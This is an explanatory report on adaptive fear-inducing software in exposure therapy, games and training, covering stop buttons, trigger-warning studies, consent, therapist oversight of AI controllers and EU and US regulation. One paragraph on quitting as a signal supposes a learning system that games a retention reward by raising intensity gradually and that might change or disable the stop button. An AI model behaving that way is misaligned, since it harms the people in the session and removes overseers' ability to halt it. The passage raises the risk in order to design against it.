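In 1989 William Sanderson, Ronald Rapee and David Barlow tested whether believing one has control affects panic. They asked 20 people with panic disorder to breathe air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can bring on panic. They told all 20 that turning a dial would reduce the gas whenever a light was on. The light was on for only half of them, and the dial did nothing. Two of the ten who believed they had control panicked, compared with eight of the other ten.

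A believable exit can therefore make an experience much less distressing even if nobody uses it. This helps horror players and trainees and has no drawback for them, but patients may benefit less if they come to depend on the exit. In two experiments on fear of pain, people who could press a safety button while learning that the pain no longer came became afraid again when the button was gone, while people who never had the button did not.

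The evidence is too mixed to justify removing the stop button, but it gives therapists a reason to think about how they present it. Since students who saw danger in the aids improved less, a therapist could explain that every program has a stop button, just as every lift has one, and that it isn't a sign of how dangerous this spider is. Patients can use it once at the start so that they know what it does. Later, a patient who wants a harder exercise can choose to put the button on a table across the room. They would lose the comfort of having it within reach, but they could still end the exercise by saying "stop" or taking off the headset.

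### What warnings do

Disclosure can also be a warning given just before the upsetting material. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined 12 studies of such warnings. In *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings* (Heterodox Academy), the researchers write that the studies had more than 7,000 participants and that 142 of the 144 results came from samples that included trauma survivors.

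The number of studies in the table comes from APS's *Caution*. The effects, in standard deviations, come from an earlier version of the analysis, reported in Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after it | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
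| Avoidance | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding of a text | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

Warnings made people more anxious while they waited for the material. The effect size was 0.43, so the average person with a warning was more anxious than about two thirds of people without one, although the interval runs from a trivial effect to a large one. Warnings did not make the material less distressing. People rarely used them to avoid it, and in some circumstances warnings made people more likely to look.

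People avoid material after a trigger warning less often than they expect to. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48 per cent of students thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material. In Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week, and nearly 90 per cent of those who saw a warning on social media looked at the material anyway, mostly out of curiosity. Those with more symptoms of PTSD, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it.

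The wording of a warning may affect how people respond to distressing material. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) describes an experiment in which 143 adults watched a 12-minute film of violence and a fatal accident. Over the next three days, people warned only that the film might be distressing had more unwanted memories of it than people whose warning described the violence and the likely reactions. A third group, which saw only an age restriction, did not have the extra memories either. The vague warning therefore seemed to cause a harm that the detailed one avoided, but the detailed warning was not clearly better than no warning. Overall distress did not differ between the groups.

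Specific warnings can also bring on the symptoms they describe. *Does Trauma-Informed Care Have a Place in Audiology?* reports that patients are more likely to feel dizzy or sick during a balance test if they are told it may happen. People putting on a headset need to know that it may cause nausea, but a therapist can add that most people feel little or none.

Fear software needs a limit on intensity even if it carries a warning, because designers can't assume that the people most at risk will read the warning and stay away. The limit has to be safe for those who read the warning and carry on. People still need a clear description of the experience so they know what they are agreeing to. Most of this research used texts, pictures and films that were the same for everyone, and people might have more reason to refuse an adaptive system.

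Anxiety before a session could also distort the software's measurements. Suppose someone's skin conductance normally rests at 2 microsiemens but rises to 4 after a frightening description of the spiders. If the Alberta software took 4 as the resting value, it would score a later reading of 8 as 2.5 out of 10 instead of 3.3, and the controller would increase the intensity too soon. The researchers could explain the sensors first, record the resting value and only then describe the spiders.

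### Who is free to refuse

Patients can refuse in principle, but many defer to the therapist. In *Making Sense of Non-Response*, a 2026 study of exposure for OCD, one patient valued hearing the therapist say "You are allowed to do this now". A patient who relies on someone's permission to begin may also wait for permission to stop. Therapists can make stopping easier by offering it as an ordinary choice. "Would you like to stay here, step back or stop?" is easier to answer honestly than "Can you manage a bit longer?" The same study suggests that the therapist's presence can work as a safety signal, but few people would conclude that therapists should leave the room. A stop button should likewise be kept even if it works as a safety signal.

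**Players** are usually the freest, since they lose little by quitting, although friends or an audience can make it awkward.

Soldiers and employees may have signed a consent form because their superior told them to. They need a way to stop that doesn't count against them. An employer could keep body readings and records of stops away from anyone who decides on promotions, and let someone outside the chain of command halt the exercise.

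People may not use their right to leave, even when nobody has formal power over them. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963, 40 men were told they could keep their payment just for turning up. An experimenter then told them to give another man what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Many sweated, trembled and stuttered, but 26 continued to the last switch. Believing you are hurting someone else is different from bearing your own fear, but these men were free to walk out, and the experimenter used only a few firm sentences to keep them there. Software that answers a request to stop with "You're doing well, keep going" could have a similar effect.

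**Children** need a parent to consent for them, but their own refusal should still end the session. They may not know that they are allowed to take off a headset, so an adult should practise it with them and treat crying or silence as a request to stop. Therapists have some reason to discourage small escapes, such as checking for exits. *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD* includes a study of children aged 7 to 13 in which those who did more of this safety-seeking during exposure improved less. But the most anxious children may both seek safety more and improve more slowly, so the study doesn't show that safety-seeking limited their improvement.

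### When a signature is not enough

Some extreme haunted attractions ask for much more consent than any clinic does. McKamey Manor in Tennessee, where staff handle visitors roughly for hours, became known for a waiver of about 40 pages. People still disagreed about whether visitors had agreed to what happened to them. In October 2023 the state's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, wrote to the owner to ask about reports that staff had continued after visitors withdrew their consent, and that people could not see the waiver in advance. The letter did not establish that the reports were true.

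The length of such a form is part of the problem. A list of everything that might happen doesn't tell visitors what will happen, because the staff decide that later from the visitor's reactions, as a controller does. A form can record that someone was willing at the start, but if they later beg to stop, what matters is whether anyone stops. Whether a waiver protects the operator in court is a separate legal question.

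### Quitting as a signal

Software can't rely on people to press the exit exactly when they have had too much, as the students in the Texas chamber show. Those who had aids in reserve had rated their fear at about 75 out of 100 before treatment, yet none used an aid in half an hour. The researchers had asked them to hold back, as a therapist might. Other people leave early, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the spider, such as a tight headset or a phone call.

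Suppose that 10 of 100 people are past the level of intensity they agreed to, and 5 of them press the exit button. Of the other 90, 9 press it too. The software should stop for all 14, because anyone may leave for any reason. But it would be wrong to conclude that all 14 were overwhelmed or that the other 86 were content, since 5 of those 86 were also past their limit.

A learning system that is rewarded for keeping people in a session may also find ways to do so that are unrelated to their comfort, such as raising the intensity so gradually that no single moment seems worth stopping. Designers should not base the reward on whether people leave, and they should make sure the system cannot change or disable the stop button. They can learn more by asking people a day later whether they stayed longer than they wanted to, or, if they left, whether they did so too soon.

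## Clinicians, regulators and the law

A patient who freezes in front of a virtual spider may never try to exit, so someone else has to notice and act. A therapist's options depend on how many decisions the software makes.

### Degrees of supervision

| The therapist | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses each step | Live sessions in the Florida phobia trial | The therapist misjudges the patient |
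| Approves what the software proposes | AI feedback in a Stockholm trial | Approval becomes a habit |
| Watches and can override | The Athens spider system | The therapist reacts only after an increase |
| Is absent | A self-help app | Nobody notices |

A therapist can do any of the first three remotely. Working remotely doesn't change who chooses the spider, but the therapist sees less of the patient and cannot catch them if they stumble.

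In the Florida trial's live virtual sessions, the therapist made all the decisions, not the software. Bunnell and colleagues explain that the therapist picked a dog, snake or spider, set its behaviour to idle, calm, active or aggressive, and placed it in the room before making it visible.

For homework, patients were supposed to practise for at least 30 minutes a day, and the headset's homework mode gave them all the therapist's controls. The therapist supervised about 35 minutes of exposure a week and assigned at least three and a half hours of unsupervised practice. Patients recorded their peak anxiety in an online form, and the next session began with a review of the homework, so a bad experience might not come up for days. The virtual reality group completed only 19 per cent of its assignments.

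The trial provides much less evidence about safety than about benefit. Phobia scores fell substantially in both groups, but the published results don't include a count of adverse events. The researchers withdrew 28 per cent of participants, largely because of money, housing, legal or health problems, and lost contact with another 18 per cent, any of whom might have left because of a frightening session. Under the trial's emergency plan, the therapist would alert the principal investigator, who could call the emergency services. Flat batteries and network errors also disrupted sessions. If a connection fails during an exposure, the software should at least stop the animal from coming closer, because the therapist can no longer do so.

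*Designing Socially Adaptive XR for Exposure Therapy* (Chrysopoulou, Katsini and Raptis, 2026) describes TRUST-XR, a system that brings a remote therapist into a virtual scene as an avatar. The therapist sees what the patient sees, talks to them and adjusts the scene from a control panel. Five people tried it on a see-through bridge while one therapist changed the height, the wind and the transparency of the floor. One participant needed a moment to breathe because the drop looked too real. Another trusted the therapist not to "push me too far".

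The participants felt safe, but the study didn't measure whether they were safer. It had no version without a therapist to compare against, and it used no body sensors. The therapist's presence could even hide a problem, since a patient who trusts the therapist may put up with more than they want to. The therapist asked for heart rate readings and preset difficulty levels, which suggests that watching and listening weren't enough.

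### AI that a psychologist checks

Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) tested supervision by approval in a trial that randomly assigned 263 adults with social anxiety to six groups. Four groups took a nine-week online course with weekly written feedback on their homework from either an AI model or a human therapist. The researchers told half of these participants the truth about who wrote the feedback and misled the rest. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and the sixth was put on a waiting list.

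Average scores on a social anxiety questionnaire fell from about 40 to 28 with AI feedback and to 26 with human feedback. Neither the feedback's real author nor its supposed author measurably affected symptoms or adverse effects.

In the trial, a licensed psychologist read every AI message before it was sent and did not need to change any. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the check is unnecessary. If the groups were equal and each participant received nine messages, the AI wrote about 800. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, as many as 1 message in 260 might still need correcting. This estimate also assumes that the psychologist would have spotted every bad message, but the trial did not test that by including deliberately harmful ones.

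*Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (ISRCTN, 2026), which appears to be the trial's registration, gives other reasons for caution. The researchers planned for 480 participants, excluded people with severe depression or active suicidal thoughts, and measured negative effects only once, at the end of treatment. The course included graded exposure, but the AI only wrote about the exercises once or twice a week and did not control what frightened people during them.

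In *Safety and Efficacy of Modular Digital Psychotherapy for Social Anxiety*, Garvert, McFadyen and colleagues (2025) tested a smartphone course with no therapist in two randomised trials, one with 102 young women and one with 267 adults. They concluded that it appeared safe and effective. Unlike the Stockholm trial, these trials tested treatment that nobody was monitoring. But people can put down a phone more easily than they can leave a virtual room, so the results cannot be extended to a headset that makes a spider more frightening every 20 seconds.

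### Watching a loop that changes every 20 seconds

None of these studies tested whether one person can supervise such a loop, but it would be difficult. A 35-minute exposure with a change every 20 seconds contains 105 decisions. A therapist who took 5 seconds to judge each one would spend almost nine minutes, a quarter of the session, looking at the control panel instead of the patient. With four patients at once, the therapist would face a new decision every 5 seconds on average.

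One therapist can probably watch one patient, but cannot properly check every choice the software makes. It would be better to require approval only for the choices that matter most. The software could lower the intensity or move among settings the patient has already managed without approval, but wait for the therapist before using a stronger setting for the first time. With the Alberta spider, the therapist would make at most 11 decisions and could spend the rest of the session watching the patient.

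An override protects patients less than approval does because the therapist can use it only after the stronger spider has appeared. That protection also tends to weaken with time, because after 50 uneventful sessions a therapist will probably watch less closely, just as a psychologist who has never had to correct an AI message may start to skim. Clinics could test for this by occasionally having an actor pretend to be in trouble during a session.

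### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, applies to software that infers how to turn its inputs into outputs. One of its recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law) excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people. The Alberta system learns from each volunteer, so a commercial version would fall under the Act. The Athens system probably would not, because it uses fixed formulas, although it makes spiders more frightening in response to much the same signal.

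Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers AI that harmfully exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

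Frightening someone who has asked to be frightened does not meet that test. Recital 29 adds that the bans should not affect medical practices, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, that follow the law and medical standards, for example by obtaining explicit consent. The recital would not protect a company whose software secretly kept anxious users in a session so that they would buy more, because that isn't treatment.

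**Emotion recognition.** Article 5 of the EU AI Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which include data about physiological characteristics, so software that estimates fear from skin conductance or heart rate would probably count as emotion recognition.

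This matters most for stress training. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which are not binding, interpret the exception narrowly. They do not accept general monitoring of employees' stress as a safety reason, but they allow emotion recognition for an employee's own training if the results are not shared with the personnel department and cannot affect the person's assessment or promotion. They also allow it for role play in education if the results do not affect marks or certificates. A police academy could therefore show officers their own stress readings, but using them to decide who passes would be a serious legal risk. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not prevent an army from using stress readings to decide who passes.

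**High-risk systems.** Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition is legal but appears in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also be high-risk under Annex I. Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and design for human oversight. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. They must also stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much.

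The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed these duties:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Most other rules, including the duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 (was 2 August 2026) |
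| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and that the first standard, on quality management, only came out that month.

In December 2026, the bans apply to a fear loop, but the requirement for a stop button does not yet apply. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A horror game released in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale without meeting those rules, as long as the studio doesn't significantly change its design.

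### European medical-device rules

Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), software intended to treat a disease is a device, while software intended for lifestyle or well-being is not. A device's maker must reduce risks as far as possible and show that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks.

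Devices fall into classes from I (lowest risk) to III (highest). Rule 22 of the regulation puts a therapeutic device in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how it treats the patient, as in closed-loop systems. The EU's guidance on medical software applies this rule to psychological treatment, using the example of cognitive therapy software that adapts the treatment of depression according to its own diagnostic feedback.

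Software that measures a patient's fear and chooses the next spider also appears to be a class III device under European rules. Its maker might argue that measuring fear for 20 seconds is not a diagnosis. The classification makes a large difference because a class III device needs clinical evidence and an independent assessment before it goes on sale. If a therapist read the same sensor and chose the spider, the software would probably be in a lower class, so makers have a strong reason to leave that choice to the therapist.

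These rules may change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would simplify the rules on medical devices and change the list of product laws in Annex I of the AI Act. The July 2026 amendment still treated medical devices as part of that list.

### The United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also starts from the intended use. In 2017, when it authorised an app for addiction, it created a category for computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders. Products in this category require a prescription and are meant to support treatment supervised by a clinician. Their makers must provide clinical data showing that the therapy works when delivered by the software, and must warn that the product is not a stand-alone treatment. Using a headset does not rule out authorisation, since the FDA authorised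 a prescription virtual reality programme for chronic lower back pain in 2021. An automated phobia treatment meant to replace the therapist would not fit the 2017 category and would need a separate route to authorisation.

On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed mental health devices that use generative AI. The FDA had not authorised any such devices at that point. The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that treats adults with depression, first on prescription and then with less supervision. Members worried that such software might miss suicidal thoughts, and discussed human oversight and monitoring after release. Their advice does not bind the FDA. It also concerned chatbots, so it only partly applies to a controller that chooses spiders for exposure therapy.

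The FDA later eased its rules for some products. In December 2025 it announced a pilot called TEMPO, under which selected makers of digital devices, including some for behavioural health, may offer them before authorisation while collecting patient data. In January 2026 it revised its policy on general wellness products, which it does not regulate as devices if they carry little risk and make no claim to treat a disease. A wellness product can be advertised as helping people relax, but not as treating an anxiety disorder. A breathing app easily meets the low-risk condition, but an app that exposes frightened people to spiders at increasing intensity may not, however it is advertised.

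**State laws** add limits on who may provide therapy. The law Illinois passed in August 2025 forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative and supporting tasks, but may not let it

- make therapeutic decisions independently,
- communicate with clients therapeutically,
- produce treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved, or
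- detect emotions or mental states.

Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Legislators had chatbots in mind, but the last item also describes the first half of any fear loop, estimating the person's fear. A therapist in Chicago who used AI to estimate a patient's fear from skin conductance might break the law even if the therapist chose every spider. A therapist who looked at the raw skin conductance instead would be less likely to break it. The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, so an unsupervised app might be legal even if the supervised version was not.

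Other states passed narrower laws in 2025. Nevada banned companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care, while Utah set rules on disclosure and data for mental health chatbots. Software that shows spiders without holding a conversation would probably fall outside Utah's law.

### Software that changes after approval

Regulators traditionally approve a fixed product, but a learning controller may behave differently after approval. The FDA addresses this with a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. The maker describes the planned changes, explains how it will test each one and assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. Changes that the maker specified at the first assessment do not require a new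 assessment, but other substantial changes do.

For a fear loop, a plan of this kind could distinguish between:

- **Learning about one patient.** The software finds out that this person dreads jumping spiders, and forgets it when treatment ends. If regulators have approved the learning method and the full set of spiders, this is the product working as intended.
- **Learning across patients.** The software gives new patients a starting point based on earlier ones. The plan should require tests on recorded sessions before each update, to check that the new version does not raise the intensity faster than the old one.
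- **Changing a limit.** A higher stimulus ceiling or a weaker stopping rule should need fresh approval, because those limits are what protects patients when the learning goes wrong.

Neither system sets these boundaries, and a maker would have to propose them. A plan also can't cover everything, because other companies control parts of the product. In the Florida trial, updates to the headset's own software caused patients to miss or reschedule sessions. An update that changed how close objects appear could make every spider more frightening without any change to the therapy software, so makers need to test again after each headset update.

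### One loop, three products

Suppose a company builds a headset program that uses the wearer's heart rate to learn which spiders frighten them. The company sells it as a prescription phobia treatment, a wellness app for people who "want to feel braver around spiders", and a horror game. All three products use the same code to pick the next spider.

| | Prescribed treatment | Wellness app | Horror game |
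|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical-device rules | Apply, possibly in the strictest class | Do not apply if the purpose really is well-being | Do not apply |
| EU AI Act, December 2026 | Bans and disclosure | Bans and disclosure | Bans, and possibly disclosure |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk, with device duties from August 2028 | Probably high-risk | Probably high-risk |
| FDA | Authorisation needed, with clinical data | None if low-risk and without disease claims | None |
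| Illinois therapy law | Restricts AI that detects emotions or decides | Exempt if it does not claim to be therapy | Does not apply |

The disclosure duty falls on whoever uses the system professionally. A clinic clearly does, but a game that runs entirely on the player's own computer may have no professional user, so the studio might not have to tell players anything under this rule. Data protection law still applies to any readings the studio collects, and the game has to follow age ratings and store rules.

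If the company replaced the learning software with fixed formulas, the wellness app and the game would probably fall outside the AI Act. They would not necessarily be gentler, because a fixed formula can still have the wrong sign, and no regulator would have checked for that mistake before release.

The wellness app is the most worrying of the three. Its buyers may well include people with severe phobias who have waited months for a therapist, and they would get the same exposure as the patients, but without screening, a diagnosis or anyone to call afterwards. A horror player who hates the game can ask for a refund and forget it, but someone who bought the app to get over a fear may blame themselves if it makes them worse and give up on treatment.

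None of these laws sets a maximum level of fear. The strictest require the maker to set limits and justify them to an assessor, while the makers of the app and the game can decide whether to have any. People can consent to seeing the same spider in all three products, but only the patient is likely to have had a professional explain what they were consenting to.
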